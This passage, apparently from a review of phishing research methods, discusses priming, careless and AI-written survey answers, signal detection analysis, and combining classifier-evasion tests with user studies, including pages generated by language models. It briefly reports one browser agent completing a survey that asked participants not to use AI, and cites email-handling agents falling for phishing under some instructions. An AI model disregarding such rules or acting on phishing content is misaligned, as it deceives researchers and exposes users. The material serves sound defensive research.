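The advantage nearly disappeared for people with the most information online, who clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails and 5–6% of the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drop specific details, which may have made the emails less personal. They used small models that ran on their own computer, and current models are far more capable. The 24.2% click rate for handwritten emails suggests that the generated ones could have been much more effective, although it comes from only 99 deliveries. All the employees had received a warning about a phishing exercise a week before it began, which probably lowered every click rate.

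The university exempted these emails from its filter too, but the researchers also tested its commercial spam filter on 3,949 of their emails, and it flagged one. The opposite happened at the hospital, where the tests sent the same message to thousands of people. The unique text and unfamiliar senders of the university emails may have given the filter little to recognise. Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have blocked their emails by sender name once it had identified the campaign.

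The automated attack cost about three cents per email, or roughly 29 cents per click. The researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on the handwritten emails, or about 29 minutes per click. For an attacker who wants as many clicks as possible, automation is clearly the better choice despite its lower click rate. The cost per stolen password can't be calculated from this trial, because the links led to a training page where recipients couldn't enter a password.

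## What can go wrong in security user studies

Czybik and colleagues' university trial had no unwarned group, so nobody can tell how much the advance warning lowered click rates. Researchers who tell all their participants to look for phishing have the same problem.

### Telling participants about phishing

Parsons and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, measured how knowing a study's purpose affects participants. They asked 117 people to play the part of someone managing 50 emails, and told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. *The design of phishing studies* reports the same advantage, but it also describes 117 participants, half of them informed, so it probably describes the same experiment.

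The informed participants became better at telling phishing from genuine emails, without becoming more inclined to call emails phishing in general. This makes results from primed participants hard to correct afterwards. If priming only made people more suspicious, researchers could estimate the extra suspicion from the genuine emails they rejected, and allow for it. But people who read more carefully also find different flaws, so priming may change how much a particular alteration matters.

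Researchers can test for this by randomising two things at once: whether participants know the purpose, and whether they see altered or unaltered pages. The quantity of interest is then

(altered − unaltered, informed) − (altered − unaltered, uninformed)

where each term is a recognition rate. Suppose informed people recognise 85% of pages with typos and 51% of unaltered ones, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, while uninformed people would recognise 45% and 30%. The typos would add 34 points in the first case and 15 in the second. A study that informed everyone would be right that typos hurt the phisher, but would more than double the size of the effect.

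The uninformed group has to stay uninformed, which is difficult when participants know each other. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes three phishing experiments on students at one university. One of the emails caused a commotion, and students may have been more alert by the third experiment. Sending the emails in a different order to each of several randomly chosen groups would at least help researchers avoid mistaking any growing awareness for a difference between emails.

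### Screenshots, role play and a working mailbox

Even people who suspect nothing may behave differently in a study, because they can't handle an email or web page as they normally would. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision*, compare the usual study settings and introduce a new one, a simulated mailbox called PhishyMailbox.

| Setting | What participants do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
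| Screenshots | Judge a picture of an email or page | Links to inspect, and any task besides judging |
| Role play in a prepared inbox | Handle another person's emails, usually in a laboratory | Their own expectations, and often an easy way to record what they do |
| Simulated mailbox | Sort emails in a working inbox in the browser | Attachments, the websites behind the links, and their own correspondence |
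| Test emails in real inboxes | Use email as usual | A record of what they noticed or thought, and control over distractions |

PhishyMailbox records when a participant opens an email, scrolls, looks at the sender details, moves the email to a folder, or hovers over or clicks a link. Researchers can therefore distinguish a participant who accepts a phishing email after checking the link from one who accepts it after a glance, whereas a screenshot study would give both the same score.

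There is still little evidence that this setting is more realistic. Reithmaier and colleagues had five researchers try the software, and they gave it an average usability score of 85 out of 100. This shows that researchers find it convenient, but not whether participants treat its emails like their own. The software also sends anyone who clicks a link to an error page, which is safe, but participants may stop clicking after a few dead links. Because no website opens, researchers can use the mailbox to test an altered email but not an altered phishing page.

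Reithmaier and colleagues quote a definition of ecological validity that requires "representative users performing representative tasks in their natural environment". They think phishing studies often satisfy the first two conditions and fail the third. But the tasks often seem unrepresentative too, since hardly anyone spends part of the day sorting emails or pages into phishing and legitimate. A mailbox with a folder for suspected phishing would also prime people as surely as a written warning. The mailbox software is more useful if participants have another reason to use the inbox, such as finding an invoice.

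### Do laboratory ratings predict clicks?

Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, checked a laboratory test against behaviour in the field. They used 84 simulated phishing emails from an earlier experiment, in which 158 people who did not know the study was about phishing each received 21 emails over three weeks. About 40 people received each email, and a browser plugin recorded who clicked. In the laboratory, 97 students rated 160 phishing and safe emails on a scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

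Emails that had attracted more clicks in the field received lower suspicion ratings in the laboratory, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (p = 0.048). The ratings therefore account for roughly 5% (0.22²) of the variation in the emails' field rankings. With 84 emails, the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to almost zero.

The field experiment may understate the relationship. An email with a true click rate of 2% has a 45% chance of getting no clicks from 40 people, and 40 of the 84 emails got none. The field ranking therefore depends partly on chance, and a larger experiment might find a stronger correlation. The result gives some support for using laboratory ratings to compare emails, but none for converting a laboratory deception rate into an expected number of victims.

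The comparison cannot show which people are vulnerable, because different people took part in the two experiments. Canfield et al. (2017), in *Replication*, compared people's scores on a phishing detection task with the malicious software, files and web addresses recorded on their computers, and found no relationship. A real relationship would be hard to find this way, because infections depend on much besides judging emails, including who else uses the computer. Still, a high score on a phishing test does not prove that someone is safe.

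Researchers studying an evasive alteration could check their laboratory ratings by sending a few of the altered and unaltered emails to consenting volunteers. They would then see whether the alteration changes click rates in the same direction as it changes the ratings.

### Removing careless people

Paid online participants earn more per hour if they hurry, so researchers often discard careless answers. In phishing research this can remove the wrong people, because phishers exploit carelessness.

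In *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021), Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues had 300 people from Mechanical Turk and 300 from Prolific each judge 14 emails, half of them phishing. They classified participants as dishonest if they finished the whole survey in under three minutes or gave an invalid answer to an open question. Everyone also got two attention checks. In the easier one, an item in a list of statements told people which answer to choose. The harder one, called an instructional manipulation check, put that instruction at the end of a long question about something else.

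| Participants | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 41% | 4% |
| Honest, but failed the harder check | 11% | 41% |
| Honest, and passed both checks | 48% | 55% |

On Prolific, the harder check would have removed 122 of the 286 honest participants. On both platforms, honest participants who failed it differed from those who passed in how accurately they judged legitimate emails. On Mechanical Turk, they also differed on phishing emails. Screening therefore changes the results of a phishing study, and the size of the change depends on the recruitment platform.

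*Careless Responding* makes the opposite case for psychology in general, arguing that leaving careless answers in the data often produces false or inflated findings and that most researchers who use paid online samples screen too little. Both arguments are sound, because they concern different people. Many of the dishonest workers on Mechanical Turk answered "yes" every time the survey asked whether an email was phishing. Suppose 40% of a sample did this while the rest recognised 51% of the phishing items and wrongly rejected 14% of the genuine ones. The recognition rate would rise to 71% and the false alarm rate to 48%. A true difference of 34 points between altered and unaltered items would shrink to 20.

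Such answers can also produce false correlations. If the people who always answer "yes" when asked whether something is phishing also claim to follow every security practice on a questionnaire, the data will suggest that good security habits help people recognise phishing.

The sensible rule is to exclude participants who never read the questions and keep those who read them inattentively. Researchers should set their exclusion rule before they see the results, and report the main comparison with and without the excluded participants. In 2021, Matsuura and colleagues found that an open-ended question was particularly good at identifying dishonest participants, some of whom had pasted in text from the internet. This check may be less effective now that chatbots can write a suitable answer in seconds.

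### Answers written by AI

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded how they filled in the form. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard five-minute survey, 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%) met at least one of these criteria. Across all three versions of the survey on Prolific, 5 of 150 people did.

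Nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot, but the suspected users answered differently from the other participants. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), although current chatbots answered it easily. They may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. In a phishing experiment, participants who did this would give random ratings with fluent explanations.

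Other estimates are much lower. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier test, Prolific's detection tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Even with no errors in the 124 human surveys, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, so the flagged responses from the survey companies might all have been written by people. The test also doesn't show how well the tool recognises a person who pastes in a few AI-written answers, the behaviour Xu and Malkin counted.

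Researchers also disagree about how worried to be. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers, and concluded that coherence no longer shows that a human wrote an answer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the case and mixes up separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The results don't conflict, because Westwood demonstrated what is possible, while the Prolific study measured what was common on particular platforms at one time, and low rates could change quickly.

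Researchers can easily miss AI-generated answers in crowdsourced studies. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing reported seeing such answers. The other 56 may have received none or failed to notice them. About one in seven of the 44 kept the AI-generated answers without treating them differently.

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 of 50 people to none after such a request, though chance could explain the difference. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. At least 27.5% of participants probably still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving pasting enabled and recording it, because pasting is a good sign of AI use.

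AI agents that operate a browser could complete a whole study alone. If an agent judged the phishing pages, the study would test another classifier instead of a person. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents on a survey that asked participants not to use AI. Claude and Gemini always refused, while Perplexity finished 7 of 30 attempts. Newer agents may behave differently. For an important result, researchers could repeat part of the experiment in person, where they can see who is answering.

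### Nationality, expertise and volunteers

Yuan and colleagues recruited only people in the United States because the pages came from American websites. That makes sense for a bank such as Wells Fargo, which many people elsewhere have never used. But the results on typos, for example, may not apply to people reading in a second language, who may overlook a mistake that a native speaker sees at once. Translating the pages doesn't fully solve this, since a translator may introduce or remove the awkward phrases that make a phishing page suspicious.

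Expertise is hard to compare between studies because researchers define it differently. People with formal training in information systems did worse overall in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, while people who reported knowing about phishing did slightly better in the webpage experiment. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, students who reported more knowledge of phishing were more likely to fall for it. But they answered the questionnaire after receiving the phishing emails, and being deceived may have taught them what phishing was. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring knowledge first, preferably with a test, and mixing the questions with others so that they don't reveal the study's purpose.

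If expertise does matter, the share of experts in the sample matters too. Suppose experts recognise 70% of altered pages and everyone else recognises 45%. People in a sample with 60% experts would recognise 60% of the pages on average, but people in a population with 10% experts would recognise only 47.5%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the real population, if the sample contains enough people from every group.

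Weighting can't correct for groups missing from the sample. The students who rated emails for Hakim and colleagues were under 19 on average and took part for course credit, so their ratings provide no information about retired people. Volunteers may also differ from others in ways that nobody measured. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, students who answered the follow-up survey had clicked the phishing link more often than students who had opened the email. A researcher with only the survey would have overestimated how many students clicked.

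### Separating ability from suspicion

A participant who calls every page phishing recognises 100% of phishing pages but shows no ability to tell them from legitimate ones. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates this ability from the recognition rate. It assumes that every page seems suspicious to some degree, and that phishing pages seem more suspicious on average but overlap with legitimate ones. A person calls a page phishing if its suspiciousness exceeds their personal threshold, much as a classifier compares its score with a threshold.

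The distance between the two averages is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of phishing that people recognise, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate items that they call phishing. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The position of the threshold is

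c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the person leans towards calling things legitimate. The rates from Yuan and colleagues' experiment give these values:

| Phishing pages seen | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| Evasive | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 0.43 |

Most of the difference between the groups is in d′, which measures how well people tell fake pages from real ones, so extra suspicion doesn't explain why people caught more of the evasive pages. Both groups were biased towards answering "legitimate", even though they knew the study was about phishing and more than half of the pages were fake. The calculation can't show whether the evasive pages were easier to recognise or the people who saw them were more skilled.

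These values are approximate because they are calculated from rates averaged over everyone. Suppose a suspicious person has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.52, and a trusting person has rates of 0.48 and 0.02. Each has a d′ of 2.0, but their average rates, 0.73 and 0.27, give a d′ of only 1.2. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging would avoid this, but it needs more pages per person. Someone with an 86% chance of accepting each genuine page has a 35% chance of accepting all seven. That gives a false alarm rate of 0 and no finite d′, because z(0) is minus infinity. A regression that estimates each person's threshold and sensitivity together works better with so few pages.

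Recognising phishing is also different from avoiding it. In *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) separately measured whether people thought an email was phishing and what they would do with it. A person who is unsure may still click out of curiosity, and a person who thinks an email is genuine may ignore it because it's boring. An evaluation of harm needs to measure what people would do with an email at least as much as whether they think it is phishing.

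### When half of everything is phishing

The high share of phishing in these experiments probably affects how suspicious a page must look before people reject it. The people who saw unaltered phishing pages rejected 14% of the genuine pages. People could hardly use the web if they abandoned one in seven genuine pages, so they must be less suspicious in ordinary life.

Suppose one of them raises the threshold until only 1% of genuine pages cause a false alarm. If d′ stays at 1.11, then

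z(hit rate) = 1.11 + z(0.01) = 1.11 − 2.33 = −1.22

which corresponds to a hit rate of about 11%. The deception rate would rise from 49% to 89% without any loss of ability. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the participants' false alarm rate in daily life, but it shows how far a laboratory deception rate could be from the real one.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, varied the share of phishing among the emails that people classified. Their results suggest that people also become worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing is rare. They found that a heavy load of emails can reduce accuracy too when half of the emails are phishing. A small experiment with plenty of phishing and no time pressure could therefore underestimate how often phishing deceives people.

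Making phishing rare in a study is hard because, at a rate of 1%, a participant would have to see 800 items to encounter eight phishing ones. A better plan is to recruit more people and show each of them one or two phishing items among many genuine ones while they work on another task. If that costs too much, researchers can run the experiment at two phishing rates and check whether the difference between altered and unaltered items stays the same.

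### Many judgements of a few pages

Even thousands of ratings may reveal little about an alteration if they cover only a few pages. *The design of phishing studies* reports that performance differed greatly between categories of email, such as types of sender, and warns against relying on a small or uniform set of emails. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, each alteration appeared on 15 pages, and 30 pages were unaltered.

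Suppose the recognition rates of individual pages have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even with an unlimited number of participants, the standard error of the difference between 15 altered and 30 unaltered pages would be

20 × √(1/15 + 1/30) = 6.3 points

The 95% interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the estimate. More participants would make the rate for each page more precise, but they couldn't show what would happen with other pages.

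Testing the same pages with and without the alteration makes the estimate much more precise, because each page's own difficulty cancels out and only the variation in the alteration's effect remains. If that effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across pages, 15 pairs give an interval of about 4 points either way. Each participant should see only one page from a pair, because they might recognise the other.

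The analysis also has to allow for differences between people and between items. The regression in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* includes a term for each participant and a term for each email. For legitimate emails, each additional suspicious cue lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. The email term allows for some emails being harder than others, so a few unusual emails are less likely to produce such a result by themselves.

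Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Each alteration in the webpage experiment received 235 judgements, compared with 1,880 for the unaltered pages. If the judgements were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points with 80% power. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many judgements of both altered and unaltered pages. Because pages vary, the numbers actually needed are higher. Most of the earlier phishing webpage studies that Yuan and colleagues list had fewer than 100 participants, so many could have missed effects large enough to matter to an attacker.

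Testing many things raises the risk of finding an effect that isn't real. If four harmless alterations each have a 5% chance of producing a significant result by accident, the chance that at least one will do so is about 19%. Researchers can correct for the number of tests or name the main comparison in advance.

A person's judgements also affect each other. Hakim and colleagues modelled each suspicion rating as

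current rating = general suspicion + current email + previous email + previous rating

with a weight on each of the last three terms. The current email had by far the largest effect, but both earlier influences were statistically significant. An email seemed less suspicious if it followed a very suspicious one. At the same time, people tended to give ratings close to the one they had just given. Random order spreads these effects evenly over the items, but only within one group, which is another reason to show everyone a mixture of altered and unaltered items.

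### Consent, deception and debriefing

Fully informing participants about a phishing study primes them to look for phishing. Yuan and colleagues accepted this and explained the study's purpose on the consent form. They used only screenshots and put no phishing pages on the web, in line with the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research. Their participants faced little risk but were more alert than most phishing victims.

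Researchers can instead tell people everything about the procedure and data while describing the purpose only in general terms. Xu and Malkin told participants that their study was about attitudes to technology and how people take part in surveys, and stated explicitly that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. Participants can then make an informed decision about privacy without learning the hypothesis. In a phishing study with a login form, recording what people type could capture real passwords, so researchers should give participants made-up account details.

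Stronger deception needs stronger justification. In the field experiment that supplied the click data for Hakim and colleagues, participants agreed to install a browser plugin they believed would track their daily internet use. They didn't know the researchers would send them phishing emails. The deception gave the researchers data that a questionnaire couldn't provide, but even this partial consent may have affected the results, since people may browse more cautiously when they know they are being monitored.

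The strongest argument for hiding a study's purpose is that informed people behave differently, as the experiment with 117 participants found. But people can't agree to a risk they don't know about, and a fake message from an employer or a bank can cause worry, embarrassment or a wasted call to a help desk, even if the link is harmless. An ethics committee therefore has to ask whether a safer design could answer the same question. Comparing two logos rarely requires sending emails to real inboxes, but estimating how often busy employees enter their passwords may require it.

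After a study, researchers should tell participants what was hidden and why, which items were fake, and what happened to their data, and let them withdraw that data. Security studies also need debriefing because someone who accepted a fake bank page may otherwise leave with a false idea of what the bank's site looks like. A participant who learns the truth early may warn others, so researchers sometimes have to delay debriefing until everyone has finished. The delay should be short if the study's emails could worry people.

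A smaller problem is whether to pay participants suspected of cheating. Matsuura et al. and Xu and Malkin paid everyone who finished, including those they suspected. Some dishonest workers get paid this way, but withholding payment based on an uncertain test would also penalise some honest workers.

### Hardly anyone repeats a study exactly

Other researchers could expose many of these problems by repeating an experiment. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched 13 conferences and workshops for replications of user studies published from 2016 to 2025. Their 1,232 search results included 24 replication papers, 11 of them from one conference, SOUPS. None was an exact replication, and none repeated an experiment on samples altered to evade a security classifier.

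Their strict definition of "exact" requires the same kind of participants and setting and the same method, and even changing a five-point scale to a seven-point one counts as a different method. Five of the 24 papers changed only the participants or setting, which is still a fairly close test of the original. The other 19 changed the method, and 14 of these also changed the participants or setting. Eight of the 24 shared at least one author with the original.

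Changing a study when repeating it can be useful. Danilova and colleagues repeated an experiment on how developers store passwords but removed the deception, which helps to show whether the deception was necessary. But when several things change at once, a different result is hard to explain. If a German study with new questions fails to confirm an American one, the original result may have been due to chance, it may not apply in Germany, or the new questions may measure something else. Mack and colleagues report that a related review by Schmüser and colleagues (2026) found many results that replications could not confirm.

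Large replications are possible when an organisation cooperates. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated earlier research on phishing training, this time with 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. They also changed the earlier design, but used the NIST Phish Scale, a standard rating of how hard a phishing email is to recognise. A common scale makes it easier to tell whether two studies' results differ because of the people or because of the difficulty of the emails.

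The webpage experiment would be a good candidate for an exact replication, because Yuan and colleagues released their questionnaire, data and code. But its phishing pages, both unaltered and altered by the researchers, come from a collection published in 2018, while the real evasive pages date from 2022. A page that matched a brand's website at the time may look outdated now, and that alone might make it easier to recognise as phishing. A replication should therefore include the original pages, to check the old result, and a new set with the same alterations, to find out whether that result still applies.

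## Combining automated tests with user studies

Researchers can estimate how often an attack succeeds from start to finish by multiplying the results of an evasion test and a user study. Even when both tests are sound, the product is correct only if participants judged the kind of sample that gets past the classifier. Researchers therefore have to plan the two tests together, around one set of samples.

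### One set of samples for both tests

A combined evaluation could have six steps:

1. Draw malicious samples at random, alter each one and keep the originals.
2. Run the classifier on both versions, at a threshold with a stated false-alarm rate, and record which samples get through.
3. Check whether the altered samples that got through still work.
4. Draw a random selection of those that do.
5. Show people these samples, unaltered versions of the same samples and some genuine items. Nobody should see both versions of one sample.
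6. Report the evasion rate, the share that still work, the deception rate and the joint success rate, with the uncertainty of each.

The joint success rate is the share of attack attempts that both pass the classifier and deceive the person. For n attempts, it is

J = (e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + eₙdₙ) / n

where eᵢ is 1 if altered sample i gets through and still works, and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the share of people it deceives. A sample that the classifier catches adds nothing to the sum, however convincing it is, so nobody needs to rate it.

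For malware, step 3 means running the program. Phishing pages need a similar check, because a page that loses the password is useless to the attacker. *PhishGen*, published in October 2026, ran this check on 28,121 imitation login pages written by language models. Software typed made-up credentials into each page, submitted the form and checked whether the page's server code had saved them. Only 38.7% of the pages passed. The most common fault was a form that appeared to go through but stored nothing, so a page could fool a visitor completely without giving the attacker a password. The published totals don't show how many of the working pages also escaped Phishpedia, but between 23% and 39% of all pages must have done both.

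In step 5, researchers also have to decide what counts as deception. Chen and colleagues point out that many user studies only test whether people recognise phishing, which doesn't show whether they would avoid doing what the attacker wants. If the setting allows it, recording whether participants enter a made-up password is a better measure than asking them for a rating.

### Why people should judge samples that evaded

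In this invented example, half of the altered pages have light changes and half have heavy ones.

| | Light changes | Heavy changes | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the classifier | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Deceive people | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Do both | 10% | 16% | 13% |

If researchers showed people a random selection of all the altered pages, they would multiply the 50% evasion rate by the 35% deception rate and report a joint success rate of 17.5%. The true rate is 13%, because most of the pages that evade the classifier are heavily changed, and the average deception rate among them is only 26%.

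The *PhishGen* results suggest that this happens in practice. For Amazon, GPT 4.1's pages had the highest average rating for likeness to the real page (3.50 out of 5), and Phishpedia flagged 86.5% of them. It flagged none of the Amazon pages made by Phi, a small model, and their average rating was 1.27. An average over all pages gives too much weight to convincing pages that the detector would have removed.

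Choosing the evading samples by hand causes a different error. Suppose a fifth of the evading pages are polished and deceive 70% of people, while the rest deceive 20%. The average is 30%, but researchers who pick only the polished pages will measure 70%. Selection can be realistic, because real attackers may also discard their worst pages, but researchers should then apply the same selection before they calculate the evasion rate.

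Papers often don't make clear how researchers chose their samples. Yuan and colleagues, for example, say only that they selected one evading page for each brand and alteration. For *PhishGen*, GPT 5 sorted the pages into tiers of similarity, and the researchers sampled evenly from the tiers. This covers the whole range of quality, but it means the overall average of 2.02 describes the sample rather than the full set of pages. Weighting each tier by its share of all pages would correct this.

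### Typos against a new background

The deception rates from Yuan and colleagues' experiment show how a joint success rate can reverse a ranking. The evasion rates in this table are invented.

| | Typos | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate (invented) | 90% | 40% |
| Deception rate (measured) | 15% | 50% |
| Joint success rate | 13.5% | 20% |

The 50% is a slight inference from the low end of the range that the paper gives for three alterations together.

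In an evasion test alone, the typos would look more than twice as dangerous as the new background. When the human results are included, the new background succeeds about one and a half times as often as the typos. It would still succeed more often at any evasion rate above 27%, which is 30% of the typos' rate.

The ranking is less certain than the table makes it look. If E is the evasion rate, D is the deception rate and SE is a standard error, then approximately

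(SE of J / J)² = (SE of E / E)² + (SE of D / D)²

If each evasion rate came from 500 pages, then with 235 human judgements per alteration, the 95% intervals would be about 9–18% for typos and 17–23% for the new background. The difference of 6.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it would narrowly support the reversal.

But people judged only 15 pages of each kind. If deception rates vary between pages with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error grows to about 11 points and the true order could be the reverse. Testing thousands more pages on the classifier would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the user study.

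### Similarity scores in place of people

Because ratings are the slow part, researchers often replace them with a number that software can calculate. For text and code, this is usually a cosine similarity. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, u and v, and the score is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. *PhishGen* applied this to the structure and text of each page's HTML. The generated pages scored 0.92 to 0.99 against the real login pages, yet people gave them an average of 2.02 out of 5 for likeness. They mostly blamed style and layout, and the HTML score ignores styling altogether.

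A cosine similarity of 0.92 may also be less impressive than it sounds. Login pages have a lot in common, so the genuine PayPal and Amazon pages might score nearly as high against each other. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.92 indicates a close match.

The study compared the generated pages with 64 real phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of files for building a fake site. Phishpedia flagged 53.1% of the kits and 15.5% of the generated pages. But participants rated only the generated pages, so it's unclear whether the human score of 2.02 is worse than ordinary phishing pages would get.

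Image similarity has some support from an older study. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) introduced a detector of the same name that turns a screenshot into 512 numbers and measures its distance from screenshots of known brands. The detector made most of its mistakes on brands such as Facebook and Dropbox, whose phishing pages often looked nothing like the real site. In a small online study, participants judging by appearance alone said they would trust 3.02% of the dissimilar phishing pages and 65.3% of the relatively similar ones.

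The difference is huge, but almost any measure could separate these two groups. A useful stand-in must rank pages within the similar group, where a phisher's choices matter. Yuan and colleagues also note that the study did not randomise page order or compare altered pages with unaltered or genuine ones.

Researchers could instead train a model on human ratings to predict the share of people who will accept a page, which is the right quantity to estimate. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) discusses models fitted to one person's past decisions about emails, and contrasts them with language models prompted to act out a personality, which have no data about the person they are imitating. A model trained on ratings is still unreliable for alterations that none of its raters saw, such as a delayed logo.

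### Language models playing participants

A researcher can also give a language model a persona, show it an email or a survey question and record its answer, then repeat this with hundreds of personas. This is attractive because it costs less than studying real people, which *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes as expensive, slow and hard to extend to many attack scenarios.

The most relevant test of this idea covers security and privacy in general. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could reproduce 30 results from 15 published studies of people. Every model's average agreement score was between 50 and 64 out of 100. None of the 30 tests involved judging phishing.

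| What the tests compare | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questionnaires about attitudes | 4 | 65.9 |
| Choices in experiments, such as whether to disclose something | 11 | 56.1 |
| Relationships, such as correlations between answers | 15 | 59.2 |

The scores for choices mean less than they seem to. Each experiment compared how often people did something under two conditions. If r is the simulated rate in one condition divided by the rate in the other, in the direction that real people showed, then for r above 1 (and up to 100)

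score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A simulation in which the conditions made no difference scores 50. If 70% of real people disclosed something in one condition and 50% in the other, a simulation that reproduced these figures exactly would score 54, while one with rates of 100% and 1% would score 100. The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so a simulation can score higher by exaggerating it. Li and colleagues highlight some scores above 95, but I would read those as a warning sign, because they require one rate to be more than 60 times the other. The questionnaire scores do use the human results, and an average of 66 means that simulated answers were typically about 0.7 standard deviations away from real ones.

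Larger models did no better. GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini 61.0, and extra reasoning did not raise GPT-5's score. One possible explanation is hyper-accuracy distortion, in which a capable model gives better answers than the people it is supposed to imitate. This would be a serious flaw in phishing research, because the study needs to measure people's mistakes. Language models have improved a lot since this test, but getting better at spotting phishing doesn't necessarily make a model better at imitating someone who misses it.

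Simulated people can also give answers that are too similar. When Li and colleagues gave the personas detailed habits relevant to the questionnaire, 754 of 759 chose the highest answer to a question about shredding personal documents. With more general descriptions of the same people's attitudes, the answers varied more, and 125 personas mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

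Research outside security has found similar problems. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that when small changes of wording greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's, even when the model had been trained specifically on answers from psychology experiments. The meaning of a phishing email can also depend on one or two words. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara) compared simulated and real survey respondents on believing and sharing misinformation, and found the two biases named in its title.

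A simulated deception rate depends on the model's instructions as well as the model itself, and a researcher could change the rate substantially by rewriting those instructions. According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), people fall for roughly 9–20% of simulated phishing, while language models that handle email failed more than 97% of the time under some instructions. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), models played employees who had to click a link, download an attachment, ignore an email or report it. Their instructions warned that the sender might be compromised and told them to take particular care to avoid phishing, which is stronger priming than most human participants receive.

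Some simulations measure actions instead of opinions. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the simulated victim completes an action outside the chat. This is a better definition of success, but the victim is still simulated.

Simulated participants seem more useful before a study than in place of one. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find problems in a study's design before real people take part. Even if the simulated answers are unrealistic, such a trial run might reveal real flaws, such as a rating scale that participants could read backwards or a question about trusting a "well-known website" that gives away that the site is genuine.

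When a language model reads someone's email and acts on it, the model itself is the target of an attack, not a stand-in for a human reader. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tests such email agents, without human participants, using messages that adapt to the agents' responses. The results are direct evidence about those agents, but they don't show how many people the same messages would deceive.

### How to check a stand-in

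Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against human responses for every new application. For an evasion study, that means collecting human judgements of samples that evaded the classifier and comparing them with the stand-in's predictions. The stand-in should be developed without these samples or any others with the same alteration. Otherwise, the test shows only that it can handle alterations already used in its development.

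A correlation alone is not enough, because a stand-in could rank pages perfectly but predict that each one deceives twice as many people as it does. Researchers need the correct ranking to choose between two alterations, but to estimate a joint success rate they also need accurate predictions of how many people each page deceives.

Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation that even a perfect stand-in could achieve. In *PhishGen*, agreement between raters was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha), and each page had fewer than three ratings on average. The average of k ratings then has a reliability of roughly

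k × 0.54 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.54)

or 0.76 for these pages. A stand-in that predicted everyone's true average opinion would correlate with the measured ratings at only about √0.76, or 0.87.

Researchers don't have to choose between people and software. They can run the stand-in on every evading sample, ask people about a random few, and use the difference as a correction:

deception rate = average prediction for all samples + average of (human result − prediction) for the rated samples

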